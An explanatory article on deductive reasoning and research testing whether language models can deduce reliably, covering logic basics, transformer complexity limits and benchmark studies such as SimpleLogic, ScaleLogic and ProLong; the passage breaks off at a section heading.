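# Deductive reasoning in AI systems, and how far their decisions hold up when circumstances change

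## What deduction is and how it can be tested in a machine

Deductive reasoning, or deduction, means drawing conclusions that must be true if the statements they rest on are true. Mathematicians use it to prove theorems, and everyone else uses it when they apply a rule to a case. Philosophers have studied it since Aristotle, and computer scientists have built machines to do it since the 1950s. Most of the AI systems that people now consult are large language models, a newer kind of system that learns its abilities from text instead of running on logical rules written by a programmer. Researchers need experiments to find out whether such a model can deduce, and whether its decisions stay sound when the wording or the circumstances change. Those experiments depend on an exact definition of deduction.

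### Valid and sound arguments

An argument has premises and a conclusion. Here is one about a delivery firm:

- Every parcel with a red label goes by van.
- Every parcel that goes by van arrives the same day.
- Parcel 17 has a red label.
- Therefore, parcel 17 arrives the same day.

The first two lines are rules and the third is a fact. The argument is valid, meaning its conclusion cannot be false if all its premises are true. Validity concerns only the link between premises and conclusion. If the firm sends half its red-label parcels by bicycle, the first premise is false but the argument is still valid. Logicians call an argument sound when it is valid and its premises are true, and only a sound argument guarantees that its conclusion is true.

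The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* explains validity with an example from the philosopher Ermanno Bencivenga, in which a person sits in a dark, windowless room, fully understanding the language but knowing nothing about the world outside. Whatever that person can work out from the sentences alone follows from them logically. The person would have to leave the room and look at the vans to find out whether the parcel argument is sound.

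Other kinds of reasoning give weaker support. Suppose the firm's records show that all 4,000 red-label parcels so far arrived the same day, and a clerk concludes that parcel 17 will too. This is induction, in which the premises make the conclusion likely, but it could still be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* gives the classic example, in which every swan observed so far has been white but the next one may be black. Abduction infers the best explanation for an observation. Parcel 17 arrived the same day, and red-label parcels do that, so it probably had a red label. This is a reasonable guess but not a valid deduction, because blue-label parcels may also arrive the same day.

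There are two ways to settle whether an argument is valid. One is to give a proof, a chain of small steps that each apply an accepted rule. For example, parcel 17 has a red label, so it goes by van, and because it goes by van, it arrives the same day. The other is to search for a counterexample, a situation in which every premise is true and the conclusion is false. The argument is valid exactly when no such situation exists. An ordinary computer program can do either for puzzles of this size, so a tester can generate thousands of arguments and know the correct verdict on each without asking an expert. Few other mental abilities can be tested against such reliable answers.

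### Two changes that leave validity alone

A valid argument stays valid when its subject matter changes. The Polish logician Alfred Tarski included this in his 1936 account of logical consequence, writing that the relation "cannot be affected by replacing designations of the objects" in the sentences (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The parcel argument has the form "every F is G, every G is H, *a* is F, therefore *a* is H", and it is valid whatever the letters stand for. The premises can be false, as in "every kettle on this shelf is a reptile, every reptile speaks Portuguese, this is a kettle on this shelf, therefore it speaks Portuguese". The terms can also be invented words, as in "every blint is a sorve, every sorve is a tam, Oko is a blint, therefore Oko is a tam".

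To test a machine, we can give it the arguments about parcels, kettles and blints and ask whether each conclusion follows. The correct answer is yes for all three. A machine that accepts the argument about parcels but rejects the one about kettles is responding to something besides the form of the argument. Invented words are also useful because a language model can't be put in Bencivenga's room. It learned a great deal about vans and reptiles from the same text it learned English from, but it has learned nothing about blints.

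When swapping words, the tester has to replace each word the same way throughout the argument and leave the logical words ("every", "some", "not", "if") unchanged. Arguments that depend on the meaning of an ordinary word are unsuitable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of inferring "Peter is Greg's cousin" from "Peter is Greg's mother's brother's son". This inference never leads from truth to falsehood, but it can fail when "cousin" is replaced with another word. Tarski admitted that he knew of no objective way to draw a sharp line between logical words and the rest, but testers can mostly avoid this problem by using words whose status nobody disputes.

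A test also needs invalid arguments, or a machine that answered "yes, it follows" to everything would get full marks. For example, swapping the fact and the conclusion gives "parcel 17 arrives the same day, therefore it has a red label." The best invalid arguments for a test have conclusions that happen to be true. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every student at a certain school is a football fan, and Kelly is not a student there. It does not follow that Kelly isn't a football fan, even if that happens to be true.

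A valid argument also stays valid when premises are added, a property logicians call monotonicity. In symbols, if $A \vdash q$ (the conclusion $q$ is provable from the premises $A$) and $A \subseteq B$ (the collection $B$ contains everything in $A$), then $B \vdash q$. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, explains why in his 1980 paper *Circumscription*. A proof is a sequence of sentences, each of which is a premise, an axiom or the result of applying a rule to earlier sentences. A proof from $A$ is therefore also a proof from $B$, since a proof doesn't have to use every premise.

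Adding a premise to a valid argument can never make it invalid, so a tester can add that parcel 17 weighs two kilos, that it contains a clock, and that the driver's name is Ana, and the conclusion must still follow. Added information that does not change the correct answer is called a distractor, and a machine that changes its verdict when distractors are added has made an error. An extra premise can, however, make an invalid argument valid by supplying a missing step, so the tester has to check each addition to an invalid argument.

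If the added premise is instead that the road from the depot is under water, most people would stop expecting the parcel today. Yet the conclusion still follows, since one of the premises says that *every* parcel that goes by van arrives the same day. People who change their minds have stopped believing that second rule, which is not a logical mistake. A machine that does the same might also be showing good sense, so a test of pure deduction must either tell the machine to take the premises as given or avoid additions that cast doubt on them. Additions that flatly contradict the premises are worse, because in classical logic every conclusion follows from contradictory premises.

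### Why decisions need more than deduction

The flood case is typical of practical life. Robert Koons, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, calls reasoning defeasible when the argument is rationally compelling but not deductively valid, so that further information may defeat it. The stock example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001), concerns a bird named Tweety. Birds usually fly, so Tweety presumably flies, but a sensible reasoner withdraws that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Medical diagnosis and most everyday planning work the same way. The delivery firm knows only that parcels that go by van *normally* arrive the same day, and the word "normally" makes reasoning from that rule non-monotonic.

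The firm cannot restore it by writing the exceptions into the rule (every parcel that goes by van arrives the same day, provided the road is open, the van starts, the driver is well, and so on), because the list has no end. McCarthy found this in his own work. Around 1960 he proposed a program that would decide what to do by deducing, from sentences about the world, that it should perform a certain act, but the sentences proved impossible to finish. Someone can cross a river in a rowboat if the oars and rowlocks are present, are unbroken and fit each other, but however many such conditions the programmer writes down, a reader can think of another. This is the qualification problem. A plan can follow validly from its premises and still fail because a condition that nobody stated was not met.

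The paper illustrates this with the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. McCarthy imagines giving it to someone who proposes walking to a bridge half a mile upstream. If bridges are excluded, he suggests a helicopter, and when he is shown the official solution, he objects that the boat may leak. The puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, a helicopter or a leak, but it doesn't rule them out either. People ordinarily get past these objections by assuming that the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from the given facts. Circumscription is McCarthy's formal rule for making that assumption.

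McCarthy then contrasts puzzles with real situations. People solving a puzzle share a convention that nothing relevant exists beyond what the text mentions or common sense implies, so they can use this assumption as a rule of inference, whereas a person at a real river would have to treat it as a guess. Most tests of deduction in machines are puzzles in this sense, because someone else has already decided which facts count and guaranteed that there are no others. They therefore leave out a good part of making a practical decision, which is working out which facts matter and whether any are missing.

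Perfect deduction would therefore not guarantee good decisions. A flawless reasoner with the delivery firm's two rules would promise same-day arrival during a flood. The logic of defeasible reasoning does not fully solve this problem, because default rules can conflict. Most Quakers are pacifists and most Republicans are not, but Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. If neither rule is more specific, a cautious reasoner draws no conclusion about Nixon's pacifism, while a bolder one treats either conclusion as permissible. The better approach depends on the stakes. Discussing a related kind of disputed conclusion, the philosopher John Horty, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that reasoners may accept it when the value of drawing conclusions is high relative to the harm of being wrong, and should avoid it as that harm increases.

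All this makes practical judgement harder to test than deduction. When a machine changes its decision after receiving new information, the tester has to know whether that information should have changed it, and there may be no program that can determine this. A few weaker requirements still apply, such as cautious monotony, which logicians widely accept. For example, if a reasoner would conclude both that a parcel goes by van and that it arrives today, then learning that it did go by van should not make the reasoner drop the conclusion that it arrives today. But a tester would need a doctor to judge whether a treatment plan should change because the patient is 80.

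### Machines that follow rules and machines that learn

Machines have been able to deduce reliably since the 1950s. In 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw had a program, the Logic Theorist, that proved theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. In 1996 a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since the 1930s. These programs are symbolic theorem provers. Their programmers write in the rules of inference, and every step of a proof applies one of those rules, so whatever the programs prove follows from their premises, barring programming errors. They may search for a very long time and find nothing. They also need their premises in a formal language, so somebody first has to turn the delivery firm's habits into formulas, and may leave out the flood.

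The open question concerns systems that learn, such as large language models. A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with very many adjustable values, which its developers train to predict the next piece of a text. They usually train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. It takes ordinary sentences as input, so nobody has to write formulas. But no programmer has put a rule of inference into it, so if it draws valid conclusions, that is because training on text happened to produce that ability.

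A model may write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought or reasoning trace, before its answer. For the parcel, the trace might contain the sentence "parcel 17 goes by van". That sentence then becomes part of the text from which the model produces the rest, much as a note on paper helps a person with a long sum.

Reasoning models are language models with special training in writing such steps. OpenAI released an early one, o1-preview, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. In February 2025, OpenAI described GPT-4.5 as its last model without a chain of thought. Developers typically train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Often the reward depends only on the final answer, because that is easy to check in mathematics and programming.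 DeepSeek trained R1 largely in this way. With this kind of reward, a bad step that leads to a right answer earns as much as a good one. Developers can reward individual steps instead, but this is expensive. For one study in 2023, OpenAI collected some 800,000 human judgements on the individual steps of about 75,000 solutions.

### What a right answer leaves open

Suppose a model answers that parcel 17 arrives the same day. We can ask whether the answer is right, whether the model reached it by valid steps, and whether the same method would work on every problem of that form. People who argue about whether AI can reason often treat these as one question, but evidence on one may be of little use in answering the others.

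A model can give the right answer without deducing it. Random guessing gets about half the answers right on a yes-or-no test, and a model that has absorbed a lot of text about couriers could produce "the same day" without using either rule. Written steps are better evidence, but a chain of thought can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer, and the written steps may not be the ones that produced it. The hardest thing to establish is that the model's method is general. There are endless problems of the parcel's form, with longer chains of rules and other subjects, and a method that works with two rules may fail with twelve. No finite test covers them all, so the case for a general method always involves some inference beyond the scores.

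In the 1960s, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the speaker's actual use of it, which is affected by limits on memory and attention. Applied to reasoning, competence is a general ability, and performance is giving right answers in the particular cases tested. Neither can be reliably inferred from the other. A child who has memorized the multiplication table can answer 7 × 8 without having a method for 23 × 47, and an accountant who knows how to add can still make a mistake on a long column of figures when tired.

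Both sides of the dispute about language models can use this distinction, but sceptics can misuse it by attributing every success to memorisation, and enthusiasts by attributing every failure to a slip. Attributing errors to slips is reasonable for people, because psychologists know a good deal about fatigue and short-term memory and can check that the errors disappear when someone gets more time or a pencil. Anyone who explains a machine's errors this way likewise needs to identify what interfered with its reasoning and show what happens to the errors without it.

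A change in conditions can show the difference between having a method and having a record of right answers. For ten years, a cook in Lisbon boils eggs for ten minutes, and they come out hard. The cook then moves to La Paz, 3,600 metres up, where water boils at about 88 °C, and the eggs come out soft, which the cook could not have predicted from the results in Lisbon alone. Machine-learning researchers call this a distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system learned from or was tested on and the cases it meets in use.

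The cook's rule had an unstated condition, so this is the qualification problem again in statistical form. A learned system can also fail under a shift if it has picked up a habit that imitates deduction on familiar subjects but fails on kettles and blints. In that case the inference is at fault, even though every premise is true. Both failures look the same from outside, because a system that did well gives a bad answer somewhere new. To tell them apart, a tester has to state all the premises, guarantee that they hold, and see whether the errors remain.

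## What language models can compute in principle and what training teaches them

Two things could stop a language model from deducing. The design of its network might make the computation impossible, however developers train it. Or the design might allow deduction, but the model might have learned some other way to get the same answers on familiar problems. Mathematicians have proved theorems about what network designs can compute. Researchers study training through small experiments in which they control the examples a model learns from, which outsiders cannot do with a commercial model.

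### One pass through the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes numbers from earlier tokens' lists into each token's list, giving more weight to those that match it well. A small network then transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the last token's list determines the next token. The surrounding program adds that token to the text and runs the stack again.

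Developers fix the number of layers when they design a model. Each layer processes all positions at the same time, so a longer text adds parallel computation but no sequential steps. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) states that information travels at most $L$ steps in one pass through $L$ layers. The model applies the same number of layers to a chain of 500 delivery rules as to a chain of two.

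A model with 40 layers might still be able to apply more than 40 rules. One layer could combine each rule with the next one, the next layer could combine the resulting pairs, and so on, doubling the length each time. Only a theorem can show that no such method works in general, and the relevant theorems come from the study of circuits.

A circuit is a network of simple gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length. The gates may compute "and", "or" and "not", or output 1 when at least $k$ of their inputs are 1. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ in a single pass if it stores each intermediate value with a number of bits proportional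 to $\log n$, where $n$ is the number of input tokens.

The proviso about bits is mild. Twenty bits are enough to number every position in a text of a million tokens, and real models use a fixed 16 or 32. A network with unlimited precision could store the whole text in one number, and earlier proofs that transformers can compute anything relied on such assumptions. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) shows that the limit still holds at levels of precision far beyond what is practical. Other details of the idealisation matter more. In *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey of the field, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) warn that the treatment of layer normalisation, a routine rescaling step, can drastically change what the model can express.

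### Rule chains

The delivery firm's rules are Horn clauses, which are if-then rules with one conclusion and any number of conditions that must all hold. For example, if a parcel has a red label and weighs under five kilos, it goes by van. A program can find everything that follows from such rules by forward chaining. It lists the known facts, looks for a rule whose conditions are all on the list, adds that rule's conclusion, and repeats until it has nothing new to add. With 500 possible statements, it makes at most 500 additions. The problem therefore belongs to P, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the input length.

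Each addition may depend on the one before it, however, and this makes the problem hard to do in parallel. Horn-clause entailment is P-complete, which means that there is a cheap translation from every problem in P into a question about Horn clauses. A shallow circuit that answered all such questions would give shallow circuits for everything in P. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore conclude that a transformer cannot solve the problem perfectly in one pass if TC⁰ is smaller than P. (They state this for Horn-clause satisfiability, which comes to the same thing, since a conclusion follows exactly when its denial cannot be true together with the premises.)

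Most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than P, though nobody has proved it. They believe it because otherwise every problem with a fast step-by-step solution would also have one that takes a constant number of parallel rounds. Deduction is easier when each rule has a single condition, as in the parcel argument, and is then equivalent to finding a route through one-way streets. A language model still could not solve this problem in one pass if another widely believed but unproved separation holds.

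The limit also applies only to inputs that are "large enough", and the proof doesn't give the length at which it takes effect. Merrill and Sabharwal accept that a transformer may solve small instances easily, so a failure on a problem with two or three rules needs another explanation.

### Writing the steps down

A chain of thought changes the situation, because every written token brings another pass through the layers, and later passes can read what earlier ones wrote. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds for an input of length $n$:

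| Number of steps written | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Problems in TC⁰ only |
| About $\log n$ | Slightly more at most, but still no general route-finding |
| Proportional to $n$ | Includes everything a finite-state machine can do |
| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems in P, including Horn-clause entailment |

In the proof, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, generating one token per machine step. The difficult part is finding the latest token that recorded a change to the memory cell the machine is now reading. Merrill and Sabharwal build this lookup from a slightly generalised form of layer normalisation. They also assume an idealised attention that spreads its weight evenly over the best-matching positions. The limits on short chains hold without these assumptions.

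So for each problem in P, there is some setting of the network's weights that lets it solve the problem by writing enough steps. The theorem doesn't show that training will find that setting, and according to the paper, running a large model for a polynomial number of passes is likely to be intractable in practice. Arguments with unrestricted use of "or" and "not" are harder still, because a polynomial number of steps would be enough for all of them only if P equals NP. Whether it does is an open question, but most theorists expect that it doesn't.

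He and colleagues tested how much the chain matters. In one task, the model receives a list of shuffles of five objects, each drawn from a set of 60 shuffles, and has to name the single shuffle that has the same effect as applying them all in order. Given another standard assumption about circuits, a model limited to a constant number of passes should do no better than guessing on long lists. The researchers trained small transformers to write down the running result after each shuffle, and these models solved lists of every length tested, from 8 to 128. When the researchers deleted the chain before the model gave its answer, accuracy fell to chance.

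The same deletion lowered the accuracy of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters (adjustable values) by 52 to 82 percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME. This second result is harder to interpret because a chain usually states the answer before it ends, so deleting the chain removes the answer along with the working. Nobody knows, either, how many of these problems a single pass could solve. Shuffling the chain's sentences did not lower accuracy, which fits the view that the last pass mostly copies an answer already in the chain. The theorems also don't require a chain to be a valid proof, or even readable.

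### How errors add up

A longer chain of reasoning gives a model more computation but also more chances to make a mistake. Suppose each step is right with probability $p$, errors are independent, and one wrong step ruins the answer. A chain of $n$ steps then succeeds with probability $p^n$. If $p = 0.99$, a chain of 22 steps succeeds about 80% of the time and a chain of 100 steps about 37%. For a 100-step chain to succeed 80% of the time, $p$ would have to be about 0.998.

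Arguments that language models can never reason at length often use this calculation, which assumes that a model never goes back to correct a mistake. If the model rereads each step and repairs nine errors out of ten, the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and 100 steps succeed about 90% of the time. A model that reaches a contradiction can also return to an earlier point and try another route, so a wrong step adds time rather than making the answer wrong. When later steps can depend on whether earlier ones were wrong, multiplying the same success rate for every step no longer gives the overall chance of success.

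Errors can also be correlated. A model that misreads "unless" as "if" will probably misread it again when it checks its work, so checking catches far fewer errors than it would if the errors were independent. Whether checking helps depends on what the training rewarded and has to be tested.

### A network that could reason and learned something else

In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022), Honghua Zhang and colleagues gave an early demonstration that what a network's design allows it to compute can differ from what training teaches it. They used BERT, a small transformer from 2018 that classifies a text instead of continuing it, and a family of puzzles called SimpleLogic. Each puzzle has some facts, some Horn-clause rules and a query, and the network has to determine whether the query follows. The researchers first showed mathematically that BERT's design allows it to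 solve these puzzles correctly, given the right weights.

They then trained BERT on puzzles that they generated in two ways. Rule Priority draws the facts and rules at random and computes the answers from them. Label Priority first decides which statements will be true, then draws rules to fit. A network trained on puzzles from one procedure scored almost perfectly on new puzzles from the same procedure but much worse on puzzles from the other. Forward chaining would have worked equally well on both.

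The network had picked up statistical cues. For instance, the query is more likely to follow when a puzzle has more rules, so a network can beat chance by doing something close to counting the rules. This correlation arises from the logic itself. Zhang and colleagues could remove a single cue from the data, but they argued that removing them all at once was infeasible. High scores on new examples therefore cannot show that a network has learned the rule its trainers had in mind. Researchers call the same ambiguity goal misgeneralisation when it arises in systems that learn goals.

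Researchers still use SimpleLogic, though newer models have replaced BERT. Roy, M and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders*, trained several small models on SimpleLogic puzzles of up to seven steps and tested them on puzzles of up to eleven. Average accuracy fell from about 90% on the shallowest puzzles to about 50%, which is chance, on the deepest. They also tested commercial models without any special training. GPT-5 got every puzzle right, whether it used English words or random strings such as "a#d}". Claude Opus 4.1 scored 93% with English words and about 65% with the strings. Trouble reading the strings, which no tokeniser handles well, may explain some of that drop, but GPT-5 solved the puzzles with the same strings.

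### Three steps, differently presented

Such shortcuts also appear in short chains of reasoning. *There's No Such Thing as Simple Reasoning for LLMs* (Ariyani, Bouraoui and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Cardiff University, used problems that need at most three inference steps. A typical problem has premises such as "Alice is not judgmental or Alice is sincere" and asks whether "Alice is sincere" follows. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) eight open models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 such problems. The models had to answer without writing out any steps.

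The test problems came partly from the same generator and partly from Zhang's two procedures. On three-step problems from the familiar generator, the models scored between 94% and 98%. On three-step Label Priority problems, Llama-3.1-8B still scored 98%, but Qwen2.5-7B fell to 73% and Llama-3.2-3B to 69%. Guessing gives 50%. The unfamiliar sets differed in presentation. Some repeated a premise, and in both of Zhang's sets the plain facts all came at the end of the list. The problems were too small to contain a new kind of inference.

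The researchers varied the repetition and position of premises separately, since neither can affect what follows from them. Repeating premises lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on both of Zhang's sets. Moving the plain facts to the start of the list lowered its accuracy by up to 14 points on Rule Priority problems. Adding either variation to the training data helped the model handle that variation, but the model trained on varied positions did worse than before on three-step Label Priority problems.

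Ariyani and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned models rely on shortcuts even for very simple reasoning. Their evidence supports this for the way they trained their models, though the size of the effect varies widely between models. The theoretical limit on a single pass probably doesn't explain the reliance on shortcuts, since the same models solved most three-step problems in a familiar layout. By comparison, OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, scored at least 98% on every set and depth without any fine-tuning. The researchers say that chain of thought combined with reinforcement learning might give more robust results than the training they used.

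### Small models trained from scratch

Fine-tuned models carry over habits from earlier training that an experimenter knows little about. Zhao and colleagues at Arizona State University avoided this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) by training small transformers from scratch, so they knew everything in the training data. The tasks were operations on short strings of letters, such as moving each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and the models wrote out the intermediate strings as their chain of thought. The models were almost perfect on combinations of operations in their training data but usually failed on new combinations. New string lengths and changed formats also caused failures. Zhao and colleagues concluded that a chain of thought reproduces patterns from the training data and gives a misleading impression of inference.

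Critics objected to generalising from such small networks to commercial models, and the experiment's design partly supports them. Training on only a handful of letter operations does little to push a network towards a general method for combining them, because memorising the combinations works just as well. Memorising works less well for a large model, which is trained on text about thousands of subjects. Each letter task also has one fixed procedure, so the network gets no practice in trying alternatives or noticing mistakes. The experiment does show that a model can write fluent steps while using a method that doesn't generalise, and reading a larger model's steps isn't enough to rule this out.

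### Training a model on deeper proofs

In a more recent experiment, Wang, Wang and colleagues rewarded a pretrained model for right answers (*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, May 2026). They built a puzzle generator called ScaleLogic. Each puzzle lists facts and rules about people with invented attributes, then gives four candidate conclusions, only one of which can be proved. The generator builds a full proof for all four and then breaks three of them by removing or altering one premise each. A model cannot tell which proofs are broken without working through them. The researchers can set the proof depth, which is the number of inference steps on the longest path from the given facts to the conclusion, and choose which logical words the rules contain.

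They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. The model earned a reward of 1 for a correct final answer in the required format and 0 otherwise, and nobody graded its steps. They then counted the training steps $T$ that the model needed to reach 90% accuracy on puzzles up to depth $D$. The counts closely followed $T = aD^{\gamma}$, where $a$ is a constant and the exponent $\gamma$ depends on the logic:

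| Logical words in the rules | Exponent $\gamma$ | Extra training when depth doubles |
|---|---|---|
| "If–then" only | 1.05 | 2.1 times |
| Also "and" | 1.67 | 3.2 times |
| Also "not" | 1.77 | 3.4 times |
| Also "or" | 2.11 | 4.3 times |
| Also "for all" | 2.60 | 6.1 times |

The training needed grows more slowly with proof depth than it would if each further level multiplied it by a constant factor, which would soon make deep proofs impractical to learn. This counts against the idea that transformers cannot get past some modest depth. But the formula for this growth is based on a few depths for each logic, up to 96 for the simplest and 14 for the richest, and mostly on a single training run per point. Starting with shallow puzzles and gradually raising the depth also reduced the training needed. For the logic with "if–then" and "and", this lowered the formula's exponent from 1.70 to 1.33.

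The trained models could handle proofs deeper than any they had practised on, but not proofs of arbitrary depth. In the richest logic, the models trained to depths 12 and 14 got steadily worse beyond those depths and did no better than guessing at about three times the training depth. Wang and colleagues had raised the limit on response length for this test so that truncated answers would not explain the decline.

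Some of what the model learned carried over to other subjects. Its average accuracy on eight mathematics and science tests rose from 49.4% to 60.1% after training to depth 14 in the richest logic, but never exceeded about 52% after training on "if–then" puzzles alone. Wang and colleagues also trained a copy of the model to imitate correct proofs. It scored 97% on new depth-8 puzzles, compared with 90% for the copy trained by reinforcement learning, but its average on the eight outside tests fell to 24%. Random rewards improved neither the puzzle scores nor the outside test scores. Since the imitation and reinforcement learning copies learned very different things despite similar puzzle scores, the earlier studies, which trained models to reproduce given answers or steps, are a poor guide to models trained by reward.

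ScaleLogic also tests how errors compound over many steps. Wang and colleagues collected 2,000 attempts at depth-8 puzzles by the reward-trained model and used a theorem prover to check the 1,768 that reached the right answer. These contained about 50 asserted steps each, and 94.6% of the assertions followed from the premises. If errors were independent at that rate, only about 6% of the attempts would have contained no false step. Since 88% of all attempts reached the right answer, many of the false steps must have been harmless, perhaps because they concerned candidates the model later rejected, or because the model corrected them. In about 11% of the correct attempts, the prover could not derive the final answer from the earlier assertions. Wang and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on unsupported answers, because their method also counts valid arguments by elimination and skipped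 steps as failures.

Six much larger models with no special training all got worse at the same puzzles as depth increased. GPT-4o, which does not write a long chain of thought unprompted, was close to guessing by depth 8. The reasoning models stayed accurate to greater depths but declined markedly beyond depth 12. At depth 28 the small trained model got 40% right, and among the six only Qwen3.5-397B, with roughly a hundred times as many parameters, did as well. The small model had practised on this kind of puzzle, so the comparison shows how much specific training can do but is weak evidence of which model reasons better in general. Each model was also scored on only 30 puzzles per depth, so a gap of ten points could be chance.

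### From small experiments to commercial models

The theorems apply to models of any size, as long as the model is a transformer of the kind they describe, but companies often don't publish their models' designs. A commercial product also includes a harness, the software that supplies the model with inputs and tools. If the harness lets the model run a program or call a theorem prover, part of the deduction happens outside the transformer. Even with chain of thought, a product with a fixed cap on its output runs the network at most a constant number of times, so mathematically it falls under the same limit as a single pass. That limit has no practical force when the cap is tens of thousands of tokens and the problem has 20 rules. Still, the theorems are a reason to distrust an instant answer to a long problem and to expect a better one from a model that can write out its reasoning first.

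Zhang's result proves that a transformer can have the capacity for a logical method, score almost perfectly, and still use something else. ScaleLogic shows that rewarding right answers can train a small model to reason to a much greater depth than before and also improve its performance in other subjects. Neither result shows which of these has happened in a particular commercial model, whose makers may have trained it on any mixture of imitation and reward. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a test puzzle is unfamiliar to such a model, because its training data are secret. Researchers have to test a commercial model itself to find out whether its deductions hold up on longer chains.

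## Tests that lengthen the chain of deduction

To test how long a chain of deduction a commercial model can follow, researchers usually write a program to generate the problems, as Wang and colleagues did for ScaleLogic. They then increase the number of steps while keeping each step as simple as before. If accuracy falls, the cause is either the added steps or something that grew with them, such as the length of the text.

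### Chains of one to five steps

The first tests of this kind used short chains. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) introduced PrOntoQA, a program that generates true-or-false questions about categories, some of them fictional or contrary to fact. It found that GPT-3 and a version of it trained to follow instructions usually got individual steps right, and went wrong less often when the statements agreed with the real world. PrOntoQA's published problems stop at four or five steps, and the program cannot make longer ones. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) had to replace part of the program to reach 64 steps.

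Leading models have since mastered the short problems. In *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*, McGinness and Baumgartner (2025) tested three leading models from each of three dates: December 2023, September 2024 and June 2025. The tests used PrOntoQA problems of one to three steps, made harder with false statements and distractors. By June 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost perfect.

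The same two researchers covered the first nine months in an earlier paper, *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls* (2025), and concluded that progress had stopped. Without special instructions, GPT-4 got 83% right in December 2023 and GPT-4o got 93% the following August. But GPT-4 had usually replied with a single word, while GPT-4o wrote about 300 tokens. When the researchers gave GPT-4 a strategy and an example to follow, it scored between 94% and 99%, so most of the apparent progress came from writing out steps unprompted. Reasoning models improved on this within a year, and three-step problems no longer distinguish the best models from one another.

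### Proofs up to 22 steps deep

In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) went much further with ProLong, a test of 2,400 problems written in the programming language Prolog. A Prolog program is a list of facts and if-then rules. The user enters a query, and the computer tries to prove it from the list. Using Prolog avoids the ambiguities of English and gives the model no familiar subject matter to rely on.

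One of the paper's illustrations, with a proof depth of 4, turns such a program into an office policy. In English, its rules are:

1. An employee may use a system if the system has approval for that employee and the employee has completed security training.
2. A system has approval for an employee if it is on the authorised list and the employee has verified status.
3. An employee has verified status if the employee has passed a background check.
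4. An employee has passed a background check if the firm has confirmed the employee's identity.

The facts are that the payroll system and the HR portal are on the authorised list, Alice has completed the training, and the firm has confirmed her identity. The query is whether Alice may use the HR portal.

Prolog works backwards from the query. Rule 1 requires that Alice has done the training, which is a fact, and that the portal has approval for her. Rule 2 says the portal has approval if it is on the list, which is a fact, and if Alice has verified status. Rule 3 reduces verified status to a background check, and rule 4 reduces the background check to a confirmed identity, which is also a fact. Every branch ends in a fact, so the answer is yes. The longest branch passes through four rules, so the depth is 4.

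In Prolog, the reader must also keep track of the order of the names. Rule 1 looks like `may_access(E, S) :- approved(S, E), trained(E)`, where ":-" means "if". The employee comes before the system on the left but after it in the approval condition. To make an unprovable query, the generator copies the facts for other individuals and changes one fact. Suppose Bob has the same facts as Alice, except that the identity record names Carol. The query about Bob then looks just like Alice's until it fails at the end of its longest branch.

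The problems grow much faster than their depth. Most rules have two or more conditions, and each condition may need a rule of its own, so the proof branches. A typical problem has 9 rules at depth 4, 95 at depth 10 and about 2,400 at depth 22, where the text is 62,000 tokens long. If a query is provable, its proof requires all of these rules. But each conclusion has only one rule, so the solver never has to choose between rules or back out of a dead end. This distinguishes ProLong from ZebraLogic, a 2025 set of puzzles in which the solver searches for an arrangement that satisfies every clue. Al-Negheimish and colleagues cite ZebraLogic's finding that accuracy falls sharply once there are more than ten million possible arrangements.

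ProLong tested eight reasoning models, released between February and April 2026, on 200 problems at each even-numbered depth from 0 to 22. Half the queries at each depth are provable, so guessing gives 50%. All eight models were nearly perfect on shallow problems, which shows that they could read Prolog. Beyond depth 10, most of them approached chance. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 kept up with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as far as depth 12, fell sharply between depths 14 and 16, and was close to chance at depth 22. GPT-5.5 remained accurate up to depth 16 and dropped to 67% at depth 20, which is still clearly better than guessing on 200 problems. The October 2026 version of the paper therefore drops a claim from an earlier workshop abstract, *Reasoning Models Lose their Way with Long Deduction*, that all the models ended up no better than chance.

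### A drift towards "unprovable"

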